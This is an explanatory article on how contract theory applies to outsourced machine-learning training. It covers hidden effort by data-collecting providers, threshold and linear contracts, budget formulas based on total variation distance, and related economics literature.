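# Contracts for outsourced machine-learning training and data collection

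## What stays hidden when model training is outsourced?

Many organisations want a predictive model but lack the data, staff or infrastructure to build one, so they pay a specialist to do it. The quality of the model then depends on work the buyer cannot watch, which is an old problem in economics. Researchers study how far the terms of payment can solve this problem. They combine contract theory, the branch of economics that studies payment for performance, with the statistics of how a model's accuracy grows with its training data.

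*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that buys a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to help decide at triage which patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. The provider gathers and cleans the training data, pays for labels, trains the classifier and delivers it for a fee. It can easily save money by labeling only part of the data, buying cheap, low-quality labels, or leaving in outliers. The hospital receives a finished model and cannot count how many examples were carefully labeled.

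In contract theory, the principal pays and the agent does the work. Here the principal is the client who wants an accurate model, and the agent is the *learner*, who collects the data and trains the model. The learner's effort is a *hidden action*, meaning that the principal cannot observe it and so cannot make payment depend on it. Economists call the resulting temptation to put in less effort *moral hazard*.

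### The order of play

The basic model has a single deal between one principal and one learner.

1. The principal announces a *contract*, a rule that maps each possible test score to a payment.
2. The learner reads the contract and decides how many training examples to collect. Collecting n examples costs the learner c_n, and the cost rises with n.
3. The learner collects the examples, trains a model and hands it over.
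4. The principal runs the model on a *test set* of m examples that the learner has never seen, and counts the correct answers, j.
5. The principal pays the sum t(j) that the contract attaches to j correct answers.

The order matters because the learner has already incurred its costs by the time it delivers the model. If the principal could change the terms after delivery, the learner would have little reason to trust them. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that the principal can commit to a test set in advance and that the learner cannot access it until data collection is over.

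Using the sample size n to represent all effort is a simplification, because a provider who buys poor labels may have as many examples as an honest one and still have a worse model. Saig and colleagues note that their approach extends in principle to other forms of effort, each with its own cost and odds of a good score, but they work mainly with the number of examples. They also assume that the training algorithm and the size of the test set are fixed and known.

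### The learning curve as a table of odds

A *learning curve* shows how a model's accuracy depends on the amount of training data, usually by recording the average accuracy at each amount. But a contract pays based on a single test of a single model, so the spread around the average also matters. Saig and colleagues call a curve that keeps this spread a *stochastic learning curve*. It has the form that contract theory needs, a *distribution matrix*, which is a table with one row per effort level that gives the probability of each test score.

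For a given model the row is easy to compute. If the model is right on a share a of all cases, and the test set is a random draw of m cases, then the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin:

probability of j correct answers = (m choose j) · a^j · (1 − a)^(m − j)

Suppose that labels cost a dollar each, that 1,000 examples yield a model with a true accuracy of 0.7, and that 2,500 yield one with 0.8. A learner who collects nothing can still deliver a model that guesses and is right half the time. With an absurdly small test set of three cases, the matrix looks like this:

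| Training examples | Cost to the learner | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 0.027 | 0.189 | 0.441 | 0.343 |
| 2,500 | $2,500 | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.512 |

Real rows are a little more spread out than this, because two learners who each collect 1,000 examples will draw different ones and end up with different models. This adds to the chance variation from the test, which accounted for most of the variation in the data that Saig and colleagues examined.

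In the basic version of the model, both sides know the whole table, including the costs. That is a demanding assumption for a hospital that went to a provider because it lacked expertise, and much of the later research tries to assume less knowledge.

### Why a flat fee buys the least effort

The learner is *risk neutral*, meaning it cares only about its average profit, not how much that profit varies. Its *best response* to a contract is the sample size that maximizes expected payment minus cost. If two sample sizes are equally profitable, the usual assumption is that the learner picks the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would be enough to make it choose that one anyway.

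Suppose the hospital has $10,000 and pays all of it whatever the model's score. The learner's profit is $10,000 if it collects no data, $9,000 with 1,000 examples and $7,500 with 2,500, so its best response is to collect nothing and deliver the guessing model. Doubling the fee adds $10,000 to each profit without changing their order, so no flat fee is large enough to make collecting data the more profitable choice. If the hospital bought the labels itself, more money would mean more data and a better model, which is why it is so tempting to assume that a generous fee secures a good model here too.

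The argument assumes that the learner cares only about this one payment. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that competition and long-term reputation may change a provider's incentives. For example, a provider who hopes to sell the hospital another model next year might do decent work for a fixed price. A provider in a single anonymous deal has no such incentive.

Suppose instead that the hospital pays $10,000 if the model gets all three test cases right and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is now $10,000 times the last column of the table, or $1,250 with no data, $3,430 with 1,000 examples and $5,120 with 2,500. After costs, the learner expects to keep $1,250, $2,430 and $2,620 respectively. The learner now does best by collecting 2,500 examples, although the hospital still cannot see any of them.

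This is a *threshold contract*, which pays a fixed sum if the score reaches a set level and nothing otherwise. The other dominant type in the literature is the *linear contract*, which pays in proportion to the score, so each additional correct answer adds the same amount to the payment.

### Why the learner keeps a profit

Under the threshold contract above, the learner expects to be paid $5,120 for work that costs $2,500. The hospital could recover the $2,620 difference if it were allowed to charge the learner that amount up front. All three profits would fall by the same amount, so 2,500 examples would still be the learner's best choice of the three. The learner would just break even, and the hospital's expected net payment would drop to $2,500, the cost of the data.

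The trick works whenever both sides are risk neutral and payments can go below zero. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010), in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, prove that the principal can then induce any feasible effort for an expected payment equal to the cost of that effort. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, describe the same solution as selling the whole project to the agent for slightly less than the agent can make from it. The agent then works hard because it keeps the proceeds. The three authors find this unsatisfying because salespeople do not typically buy the company they work for. The objection also applies to data labelling, since a labelling firm would not normally buy a hospital's triage department.

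Models of outsourced training therefore impose *limited liability*, which means that payments cannot be negative and the learner can at worst work for nothing. Because the hospital cannot fine a learner for a bad score, it has to reward a good score generously, which makes hidden effort expensive to buy.

### A score of 0.74

Saig and colleagues consider a principal who receives a model that scores 0.74 and cannot tell how much data the learner collected. The learner may have collected plenty but happened to draw an uninformative sample, or it may have collected little. If the test set is small, a few unusual cases can also lower a good model's score.

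How plausible the excuse is depends on the models' accuracies and the size of the test set. On a more realistic test set of 100 patients, the better of the two trained models in the table, with a true accuracy of 0.8, gets 74 or fewer right about 9% of the time. The worse model, with a true accuracy of 0.7, gets 74 or more right about 22% of the time. The worse model is about twice as likely as the better one to score exactly 74, so that score is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

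Noisy output can sometimes prove that an agent shirked. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) describes a case in which output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent who put in the agreed effort can never produce less than that effort, so a harsh enough penalty for any lower output deters shirking. A test score cannot provide this proof, because a model whose accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1 can get any score. Even if it could, limited liability would weaken the penalty.

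The principal may also not know the best accuracy that the task allows, a problem Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call the *hidden state*. An accuracy of 0.74 might be excellent for predicting a rare complication but poor for reading clean scans. This problem is separate from hidden action, and even a test set large enough to measure accuracy almost perfectly wouldn't show the principal what accuracy was achievable.

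### Reading effort from results

Holmstrom explained how a contract can use evidence this weak. The outcome serves as a signal of the action that the principal cannot see, and the optimal contract sets bonuses and penalties according to how strongly each outcome suggests that the agent did or did not do the agreed work. He also cautioned that a principal who knows the odds and the agent's preferences can work out beforehand what a rational agent will do under a given contract, and so learns nothing new about effort from the outcome. In the example above, the hospital knows that its learner will collect 2,500 examples, so a score of one out of three should not change its mind. It must still withhold the money, because the prospect of losing it made the effort worthwhile for the learner.

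This produces sensible contracts only if better results are stronger evidence of high effort. The standard condition is the *monotone likelihood ratio property* (MLRP), which requires that for any two effort levels, the probability of a score under the higher effort divided by its probability under the lower effort must not fall as the score rises. In the table, comparing 2,500 examples with 1,000 gives ratios of 0.30, 0.51, 0.87 and 1.49 for zero to three correct answers. Each additional correct answer multiplies the ratio by 12/7. On the test with 100 patients, the ratio is about 0.5 at 74 correct answers and about 13 at 80.

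The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) can fail. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives an example in which profit is effort, which ranges from 0 to 0.9, plus luck, which is worth 0 or 1 with even odds. A profit of 1.0 then requires good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 requires bad luck and a little effort, so it would be reasonable to pay more for the smaller profit. For learning curves, Saig and colleagues note that MLRP holds whenever accuracy rises with the amount of data and the scores are binomial.

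### From 1979 to the two papers of 2023

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) traces the hidden-action model to Holmstrom's paper and to Hart and Grossman's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983). Holmstrom's agent had to be risk averse, because the problem would have disappeared with a risk-neutral one. In the newer models, limited liability keeps the problem from disappearing. Earlier analyses had mostly described the agent's choice by the condition that a small change of effort brings no gain, but the economist James Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut is not valid in general. Hart and Grossman instead fix an action and look for the best contract that makes the agent choose it. Under their assumptions, this is a convex optimisation problem and therefore tractable. The principal can repeat this for every action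 and keep the most profitable contract. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, each step is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

Economists developed the model with insurance, farm tenancy and sales commissions in mind. In 2023 two groups applied it to machine learning, Saig and colleagues at the Technion in Haifa and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues at Berkeley, and each paper cites the other as concurrent work. Researchers have since applied the same framework to the purchase of AI output. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), for instance, the costly action is the choice of which generative model to run, and the assumption about scores is again MLRP. According to the 2026 survey, however, providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic still usually charge by the token (a short piece of text) or by subscription, and neither price depends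 on how good the answer is.

### Two kinds of principal

The 2023 papers share nearly everything described so far. Where they part is over what the principal wants.

Saig and colleagues give the principal a budget B and look for the contract that achieves the highest expected accuracy when no payment can exceed B. The principal gains nothing from unspent money. The budget must cover the largest possible payment, so a contract that promises $10,000 for a perfect score requires a budget of $10,000 even if the learner earns it only half the time.

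Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not cap the payment. If the model's true accuracy is a and the payment is t, the principal's utility is a − βt, where β is a positive weight on money relative to accuracy. The learner's utility is t − αn, where α is the cost of one example and n is the number of examples. This principal cares about the average payment and gains from each dollar saved.

A principal with a fixed budget and one who weighs payment against accuracy can prefer different contracts for the same learner. In the small example, a bonus of about $8,880 for three correct answers is just enough to get the learner to collect 2,500 examples, at an expected payment of about $4,540. A principal with a budget of $10,000 chooses this contract because it yields the highest accuracy available. Suppose the other principal values $1,000 as much as five percentage points of accuracy. To that principal,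 the contract is worth 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57. A bonus of about $4,590 would lead the learner to collect only 1,000 examples, but the expected payment would fall to about $1,570. That contract is worth 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, so the second principal prefers it even though the model is less accurate.

The papers also differ in what they assume is known. The main theorems of Saig and colleagues require the full distribution matrix. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need only a formula for average accuracy, in which the shortfall from the best attainable level shrinks as a power of n, and they allow scores to vary around that average in any way. With these different assumptions, Saig and colleagues show that a threshold contract is optimal under certain conditions on the learning curve, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a linear contract secures at least 1 − 1/e,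 or about 63%, of the *first-best* utility, meaning what the principal would get if nothing were hidden.

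## What is the cheapest contract when the learner can work hard or not?

In the simplest version of the problem, the learner can either collect a small training set and deliver a mediocre model, or collect a large one and deliver a better model. The principal wants the better model and must decide how much to pay for each test score. Saig and colleagues derive the exact solution, called the *min-budget contract*, for a principal who has a fixed budget and wants to minimize the largest payment it might owe.

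Suppose that low effort yields a model with a true accuracy of 0.8, that high effort yields one with 0.9, and that the principal tests the model on ten items. Low effort is free and high effort costs 1, so a payment of 3 means three times the cost of working hard. If scores follow the binomial distribution, the odds are:

| Correct answers | Probability, low effort | Probability, high effort | Difference (high − low) | Ratio (high / low) |
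|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.349 | +0.241 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 0.268 | 0.387 | +0.119 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.194 | −0.108 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.201 | 0.057 | −0.144 | 0.29 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.121 | 0.013 | −0.108 | 0.11 |

### The smallest payment that works

The learner works hard if doing so is at least as profitable as not doing so. Let f1(j) and f2(j) be the probabilities of j correct answers under low and high effort, c1 and c2 the costs, and t(j) the payment for j correct answers. The condition is

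sum over j of f2(j) · t(j) − c2 ≥ sum over j of f1(j) · t(j) − c1

which rearranges to

sum over j of [f2(j) − f1(j)] · t(j) ≥ c2 − c1

The left side is the extra pay the learner can expect from working hard, and the right side is the extra cost. Adding a dollar to the payment for ten correct answers raises the extra pay by 24 cents, and adding a dollar to the payment for nine raises it by 12 cents. Adding a dollar to the payment for eight lowers the extra pay by 11 cents, because a lazy learner is more likely than a diligent one to score exactly eight.

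If no payment may exceed B, the principal creates the strongest incentive by paying B for every score that is more likely under high effort and nothing for any other score. In the example, the principal pays B for nine or ten correct answers. Working hard raises the learner's expected pay by B times the sum of the positive differences in probability, or B × 0.360.

Statisticians call that sum the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. They usually define it as half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, which gives the same number because each column of probabilities adds up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel out. It is also the largest gap between the two effort levels in the probability of any set of scores. Here, a diligent learner gets at least nine right 73.6% of the time and a lazy one 37.6% of the time, and no other way of dividing the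 scores into passes and fails separates the two learners by more than these 36 percentage points.

Theorem 1 of Saig and colleagues states the result in general:

- t(j) = B if f2(j) ≥ f1(j), and t(j) = 0 otherwise
- B = (c2 − c1) / total variation distance

In the example, B is 1/0.360, or about 2.78. The learner receives B with probability 0.736 if it works hard, so the expected payment is about 2.04. Scores that are equally likely under both effort levels do not affect the incentive. The theorem includes them among the rewarded scores, which does not matter to a principal who cares only about the maximum payment, but a principal who wanted to lower the expected payment would leave them out.

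The payment must be at least B. If the principal offered 2.70, working hard would raise the learner's expected payment by only 0.97, which is less than the effort costs, so the learner would deliver the free model. That model would still sometimes get nine correct answers by luck, so the principal would pay about 1.01 on average and get no effort in return.

### How the distance sets the price

If the distance is 1, no score can occur under both effort levels, so the principal can tell the effort from the score and need only offer c2 − c1, the extra cost of working hard. If the distance is 0, the scores have the same odds whatever the learner does, so extra effort never raises the learner's expected pay and no budget is large enough to induce it.

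Between the extremes, the required payment depends on how clearly the test separates the two models. If low effort gave an accuracy of 0.89 instead of 0.8, the distance would shrink to about 0.039 and the payment would have to be nearly 26 times the cost of the effort. A hospital that did the work itself could gain the last percentage point of accuracy for just the cost of the effort, but one that delegates needs a far larger budget because ten test items barely distinguish the two models.

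The costs don't affect the pass mark. If hard work cost 5, the principal would still require nine correct answers but would pay five times as much. If low effort also has a cost, the formula for B covers only the difference between the two costs, and the learner might expect a loss on the deal. Saig and colleagues solve this by adding c1 to every payment, which doesn't change how the two options compare and ensures that the learner at least breaks even on average.

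### When a perfect score should earn nothing

The theorem holds for any two distributions of scores. In general it yields an *all-or-nothing contract*, which pays a fixed sum for some set of scores and nothing for the rest. If the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) holds, the rewarded scores are the highest ones, so the contract is a threshold contract. MLRP holds in the example, where each additional correct answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.25.

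It fails in some simple cases. Suppose a lazy learner hands over an off-the-shelf model that has a 50% chance of suiting the hospital's patients. The model's accuracy is 0.99 if it suits them and 0.5 if it doesn't. The lazy learner gets all ten answers right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the learner who trains a model with an accuracy of 0.9. The min-budget contract pays about 1.97 for eight or nine correct answers and nothing for ten.

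No hospital would sign this contract. It also has a practical flaw, because a learner with an excellent model could make the model slightly worse on purpose. *Optimal Contracts for Risk Managers* (Jung, 2018) deals with the same problem in finance, where a manager might destroy part of a good result. It considers only contracts in which pay never falls as the result improves. With that restriction, the hospital's best contract pays about 2.48 for eight or more correct answers. Ruling out sabotage adds about a quarter to the budget in this case.

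### What the learner earns above its cost

Under the min-budget contract with a pass mark of nine, the diligent learner receives 2.04 on average for work that costs 1, a profit of 1.04. A learner that did nothing would make the same profit, since it would pass 37.6% of the time and collect 2.78 for each pass. To make hard work worthwhile, the principal must leave the learner at least as much profit as it could make by luck.

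*On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) calls this profit the *limited-liability rent* and notes that it leads the principal to ask for less effort than would be efficient. In the example, suppose the improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 1.2 to a principal who cares about the average payment. The work costs only 1, so high effort is efficient, and the principal would order it if effort were visible. When effort is hidden, even the contract with the lowest expected payment costs about 1.44, so the principal is better off with the free model.

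### A small maximum or a small average

The *min-pay contract* induces high effort at the lowest expected payment. In the example, it pays about 4.14 for ten correct answers and nothing for nine. A linear contract that pays 1 per correct answer can also induce high effort, because working hard raises the expected number of correct answers from eight to nine, and the extra payment just covers the cost of the extra effort.

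| Contract | Largest payment | Expected payment | Learner's expected profit | Chance that a diligent learner gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 per correct answer | 10 | 9 | 8 | almost 0 |
| Pass mark 8 | 3.97 | 3.69 | 2.69 | 7% |
| Pass mark 9 (min-budget) | 2.78 | 2.04 | 1.04 | 26% |
| Pass mark 10 (min-pay) | 4.14 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 65% |

All four contracts buy the same model. The linear contract is by far the most expensive because it pays for eight correct answers that the principal could expect for free. With a budget of 3, the principal could offer only 0.30 per correct answer. Working hard would then raise the learner's expected pay by 0.30 but cost the learner 1, so the learner would not do it. A pass mark of nine secures high effort without using the whole budget.

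The two pass marks at the bottom of the table are each best for a different aim. With a pass mark, the required payment is the cost of effort divided by the gap between the diligent and the lazy learner's chances of passing. A principal with a limited budget therefore wants the gap to be as wide as possible, and it is widest at nine. The expected payment depends instead on the ratio of the two chances:

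expected payment = cost of effort / (1 − lazy learner's chance / diligent learner's chance)

A lazy learner is 51% as likely to pass as a diligent one when the pass mark is nine, and only 31% as likely when it is ten. The higher mark narrows the absolute gap between their chances of passing, so each payment has to be larger. But it also reduces the learner's profit, because passing depends less on luck.

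Jung explains that a dollar promised for passing costs the principal, on average, a dollar times the probability of having to pay it. The incentive it creates is a dollar times the effect of effort on that probability. To minimize the average payment, the principal should put all the money where it creates the most incentive per expected dollar. Dütting and colleagues note that with two effort levels, this means paying only for the score with the highest likelihood ratio. Under MLRP, that is a perfect score.

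The principal can also choose a cap between 2.78 and 4.14. As the cap rises over this range, the payment for nine correct answers falls steadily to zero and the average payment falls from 2.04 to 1.44. With a cap of 3.5, for example, the contract with the lowest expected payment pays 3.5 for ten correct answers and about 1.31 for nine, which averages about 1.73.

Saig and colleagues consider the min-pay contract impractical for outsourced training. They compare the two contracts on a 15-item test where the learner's accuracy is 0.5 with low effort and 0.8 with high effort. The min-budget contract pays about 1.27 for ten or more correct answers. The min-pay contract pays about 28.4 for a perfect score, which a learner who works hard achieves only 3.5% of the time. With the min-pay contract, the principal saves about 0.19 on average but needs a budget more than 20 times as large. Saig and colleagues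 add that even a slight dislike of risk would change how a learner responds to such a small chance of payment, and the problem gets worse with larger tests. The min-pay contract suits a risk-neutral learner and a principal with unlimited funds, but few real deals involve both.

### The contract as a hypothesis test

The min-budget contract resembles a statistical test of whether the learner worked hard, and Theorem 2 of Saig and colleagues makes the resemblance exact. A *hypothesis test* is a rule that uses data to choose between two explanations, in this case low effort (the default, or null hypothesis) and high effort. Dividing every payment by B gives a number between 0 and 1 for each score, which we can read as the probability that the test chooses high effort given that score. For an all-or-nothing contract, this number is always 0 or 1.

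Such a test can make two kinds of error. A type-1 error means passing a lazy learner, and a type-2 error means failing a diligent one. The learner's incentive to work is B times the difference between the diligent and the lazy learner's chances of passing. The diligent learner's chance is 1 minus the type-2 error rate, and the lazy learner's chance is the type-1 error rate. The learner therefore works hard exactly when

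type-1 error rate + type-2 error rate ≤ 1 − (c2 − c1) / B

A small budget thus requires an accurate test. At a pass mark of nine, the error rates are 0.376 and 0.264, which sum to 0.640, or 1 − 1/2.78. For the min-pay contract, they are 0.107 and 0.651, which sum to 0.759, or 1 − 1/4.14. The linear contract also fits this pattern if we treat seven correct answers as a pass with probability 0.7. Its error rates are then 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

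The smallest sum of errors any test can achieve is 1 minus the total variation distance. The test that achieves it picks whichever explanation makes the observed score more likely, and the min-budget contract pays by the same rule. By Theorem 2, a contract with maximum payment B is optimal if and only if the corresponding test has the smallest possible sum of errors and that sum equals 1 − (c2 − c1)/B.

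Saig and colleagues identify this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about the best test between two explanations. Their version minimizes the sum of the two error rates, and they call the resulting test "most powerful". Textbooks usually use that term for the test with the lowest type-2 error rate at a type-1 error rate fixed in advance, often 5%. Both problems lead to a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, but in the textbook version the cutoff depends on the chosen type-1 rate and need not be 1.

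In the ten-item example, a lazy learner gets a perfect score 10.7% of the time, so even the strictest pass mark would fail to meet the 5% standard of ordinary statistical practice. A principal with a limited budget has no reason to apply that standard, because passing a lazy learner and failing a hard-working one weaken the incentive equally. One percentage point more of either error narrows the gap between the two learners' chances of passing by the same amount.

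The analogy is also limited because a statistician tries to estimate something unknown, while a principal tries to control an action, as Demougin and Fluet (1998) stress in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*. As in Holmstrom's argument, the principal already knows that the learner will work hard. The roughly one in four learners who miss a pass mark of nine are therefore diligent but unlucky, and they must still go unpaid.

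### Bonus contracts before 2023

Economists have studied single bonuses for risk-neutral agents with limited liability since at least the 1990s. *Incentive Contracting Under Limited Liability* (Park, 1995) examined whether a performance bonus could achieve the first-best outcome when the agent could not rent the whole project from the principal. *Limited Liability and Bonus Contracts* (Kim, 1997) derived the exact condition under which a first-best contract exists and showed that a bonus is the most efficient form of contract.

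Demougin and Fluet then showed that the principal can reduce all the available information to a single yes or no. In one of their examples, an agent's work undergoes n independent checks, each with the same chance of success, and the agent receives the bonus only if the work passes all n. With ten checks, this is the min-pay contract in the table above. They also let the principal impose a limited fine. Each additional dollar of permitted fine lowers the expected payment by a dollar, until the agent breaks even. In the ten-item example, being able to fine the learner 0.44 for anything less than a perfect score would be enough to eliminate its profit.

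*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2000) studies long-term relationships in which no court enforces the agreement. A promised bonus is then credible only if the relationship is worth more to the principal than the money, which limits the size of the bonus. Levin found that with hidden effort, the best contract makes one uniform payment whenever performance exceeds a cutoff. The published version (2003) describes this result as two levels of compensation. The setting is quite different from a one-off deal with a hospital, but a ceiling on pay and a risk-neutral agent lead to the same shape of contract.

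The best contract has a different shape if the agent dislikes risk. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, found that with a minimum wage it resembles a stock option, with flat pay for poor results and rising pay above some level. If the agent earns more than it needs to accept the job, pay starts rising no lower than the point where extra effort starts to make results more likely. That point corresponds to the cutoff in Theorem 1, but pay climbs gradually instead of jumping to the maximum. Kadan and Swinkels also allow for general upper and lower limits on pay, as do Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008) in the journal article *Moral hazard with bounded payments*.

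The closest recent result is in *Optimal Incentive Contracts With Bonus Caps* (Chi and Olsen, 2025), which studies two risk-neutral parties and a limited bonus. Under a condition on the likelihood ratio, the best contract pays the maximum bonus whenever the ratio exceeds a cutoff. The ratio is the proportional change in a result's probability when effort rises slightly, so a cutoff of zero corresponds to the rule in Theorem 1, but the cutoff need not be zero. The contract with a cap of 3.5 shows one reason for a stricter rule: when the cap is higher than needed to motivate hard work, the principal can save money by concentrating pay on the results that are the strongest evidence of it. The partial payment for nine correct answers arises only because test scores are whole numbers.

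The 2023 paper by Saig and colleagues was new in its objective and its price, not in its use of a single bonus, though it does not cite these earlier papers on bonus contracts. Demougin and Fluet, Kadan and Swinkels, and Jung all minimize the expected payment, whereas Saig and colleagues minimize the maximum, which suits a client with a fixed budget. For two effort levels, they derive an exact price that depends only on the extra cost of effort and the total variation distance, with no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Hart and Grossman noticed in 1983 that likelihood ratios link contracts with statistical inference, but Saig and colleagues tie the required budget to the error rates of the best test. Their proof of Theorem 1 uses linear programming rather than statistics, so it also gives a new proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for any finite set of outcomes.

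## When is one accuracy threshold enough if effort has many levels?

A learner can usually choose among more than two amounts of work, such as labelling 1,000, 1,400 or 2,000 examples. A contract that makes labelling 2,000 more profitable than labelling 1,400 may still leave the learner better off labelling none. When there are only two effort levels and scores satisfy MLRP, the cheapest contract uses a single pass mark. Whether one pass mark is enough for more levels depends on how quickly the learner's chance of passing grows as it spends more.

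### One linear program per training-set size

Like Hart and Grossman, Saig and colleagues consider one action at a time. They find the min-budget contract for each training-set size, and the principal then picks the size that gives the highest accuracy among those whose contracts fit the budget. The principal gives up no accuracy this way, because it can replace any affordable contract with the min-budget contract that induces the same size. It can also skip every size that costs more than the budget, since the learner would be sure to lose money on it and could instead deliver a guessing model at no cost.

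Let f_i(j) be the probability of j correct answers with the target size i, and c_i the cost of that size. The min-budget contract solves this linear program:

minimize B, subject to

- 0 ≤ t(j) ≤ B for every score j
- sum over j of f_i(j) · t(j) − c_i ≥ sum over j of f_k(j) · t(j) − c_k for every other size k

The first condition caps the payments. The second is the incentive condition from the two-level problem, repeated for every other size k. With a ten-item test and 23 possible sizes, the program has 12 unknowns (11 payments and B) and 22 incentive conditions. The min-pay contract satisfies the same incentive conditions and differs only in what it minimizes. If the learner insists on a guaranteed fee, the principal adds that fee to every payment, and the budget rises by the same amount.

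Every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Rearranging the dual that Saig and colleagues write out gives a formula for the required budget. Imagine a learner who picks at random among the sizes other than the target, with fixed odds. This mixture has an average cost and its own distribution of scores. The budget must then be

B = the largest value, over all mixtures, of (c_i − average cost of the mixture) / (total variation distance between the target's scores and the mixture's)

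With a single alternative, this is the two-level formula. With several, the principal must pay enough to deter the most tempting mixture of them.

### Amounts of data that no contract can buy

If some mixture has exactly the same distribution of scores as the target and costs less, the distance in the formula is zero and no budget is large enough. In their survey, Dütting and colleagues credit *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991) with the general result that a principal can induce an action if and only if no cheaper mixture of the other actions reproduces its distribution of outcomes. Under any contract, such a mixture earns the same expected payment at a lower average cost, so at least one of its actions must be more profitable for the agent than the target.

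Suppose the test has only one item. A learner with no data is right half the time at no cost, one with 1,000 examples is right 60% of the time at a cost of 1, and one with 4,000 examples is right 90% of the time at a cost of 2. Collecting nothing with probability 3/4 and 4,000 examples with probability 1/4 also gives a 60% chance of a correct answer, but costs only 0.5 on average. The principal must pay a bonus of at least 10 for a correct answer to make 1,000 examples as attractive as none, but any bonus above 3.33 makes 4,000 more attractive than 1,000.

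This would matter little to a hospital, since a bonus of 5 is enough to buy the best of the three models. In their computations, Saig and colleagues enforce the incentive conditions only against less accurate alternatives. Under MLRP, the principal can always induce the largest training set, because it has a better chance of a perfect score than any other size or mixture of other sizes.

### Three efforts and no single pass mark

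MLRP does not guarantee that a threshold contract is the cheapest. Saig and colleagues show this with a ten-item test and three effort levels:

| Effort | Cost | True accuracy | Chance of exactly 7 correct | Chance of 7 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.50 | 12% | 17% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.65 | 25% | 51% | 26% |
| High | 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 88% | 68% |

The cheapest threshold contract that induces high effort pays 1.51 for seven or more correct answers. With a threshold of eight, the payment would have to be about 1.60. The min-budget contract pays 1.46 for eight or more correct answers and 1.10 for exactly seven, so the best threshold contract needs a budget about 3% larger.

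A score of seven is the difficult case because paying for it discourages low effort but encourages medium effort. High effort produces this score more often than low effort does, and medium effort produces it most often. The most tempting mixture in this example is low effort 38% of the time and medium effort 62% of the time. A score of seven is exactly as likely under that mixture as under high effort, which is why the contract can pay part of the maximum for it.

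### Why a simpler contract can be harder to find

A principal might prefer an all-or-nothing contract, which pays either a fixed sum or nothing, even if it costs slightly more. Without MLRP, the scores that should trigger payment may not be the highest, and Saig and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest all-or-nothing contract is *NP-hard*. No known efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

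The proof translates 3SAT, a famous hard problem, into a contract. Solving 3SAT means setting a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. Each variable becomes a test outcome, and paying for that outcome means setting the variable to true. Each clause becomes a free alternative to the target effort, and the more ways the chosen settings satisfy the clause, the better the contract deters that alternative. An all-or-nothing contract therefore stays within a certain budget only if the settings satisfy every clause.

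The linear program avoids this difficulty because it allows payments between zero and the maximum. A principal who considers only threshold contracts also avoids it, because a ten-item test has only ten useful pass marks to try. Without that restriction, there are 2,048 ways to divide the test's 11 possible scores into paid and unpaid ones, and each extra item doubles that number. The probabilities in the proof do not resemble a learning curve, so the result gives little reason to expect this difficulty with ordinary training data.

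### Diminishing returns bring the threshold back

Suppose the principal wants the largest training set available and sets the pass mark at the lowest score that is more likely with the largest set than with the second largest. *Concave MLRP* requires that MLRP holds and that the chance of reaching this pass mark rises with cost at a diminishing rate. Economists often assume the stricter *concavity of distribution function property*, which requires the same diminishing rate for every possible pass mark.

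The example above violates the condition because returns per unit of cost increase with effort. At a pass mark of eight, moving from low to medium effort raises the learner's chance of passing by 21 percentage points at a cost of 0.45, while moving from medium to high raises it by 42 points at a cost of 0.55.

Now suppose that medium effort costs only 0.3. Moving from low to medium effort yields about 69 points per unit of cost, and moving from medium to high yields about 59, so returns diminish. To keep the learner from dropping to medium effort, the principal must pay 0.7/0.416, or about 1.68, for eight or more correct answers. Deterring low effort with the same pass mark takes only 1/0.623, or about 1.60. A payment of 1.68 therefore deters both, and the cheapest contract is again a threshold. The budget has risen from 1.46 because medium effort now costs less and is more tempting.

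Theorem 4 of Saig and colleagues generalizes this calculation. Let s_k be the chance of passing with size k, and let N be the largest size. Deterring size k at this pass mark requires a payment of (c_N − c_k) / (s_N − s_k). When s is a concave function of cost, this ratio is largest for size N − 1, so a payment that deters the learner from cutting back one step also deters every bigger cut. Only this one incentive condition *binds*, so the principal can apply the two-level formula to sizes N − 1 and N.

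Mirrlees showed that checking only small reductions in effort is not a valid shortcut in general, but it works under concave MLRP. Chi and Olsen's capped-bonus contract keeps its simple form whether or not the shortcut is valid, as long as the likelihood ratio meets their condition.

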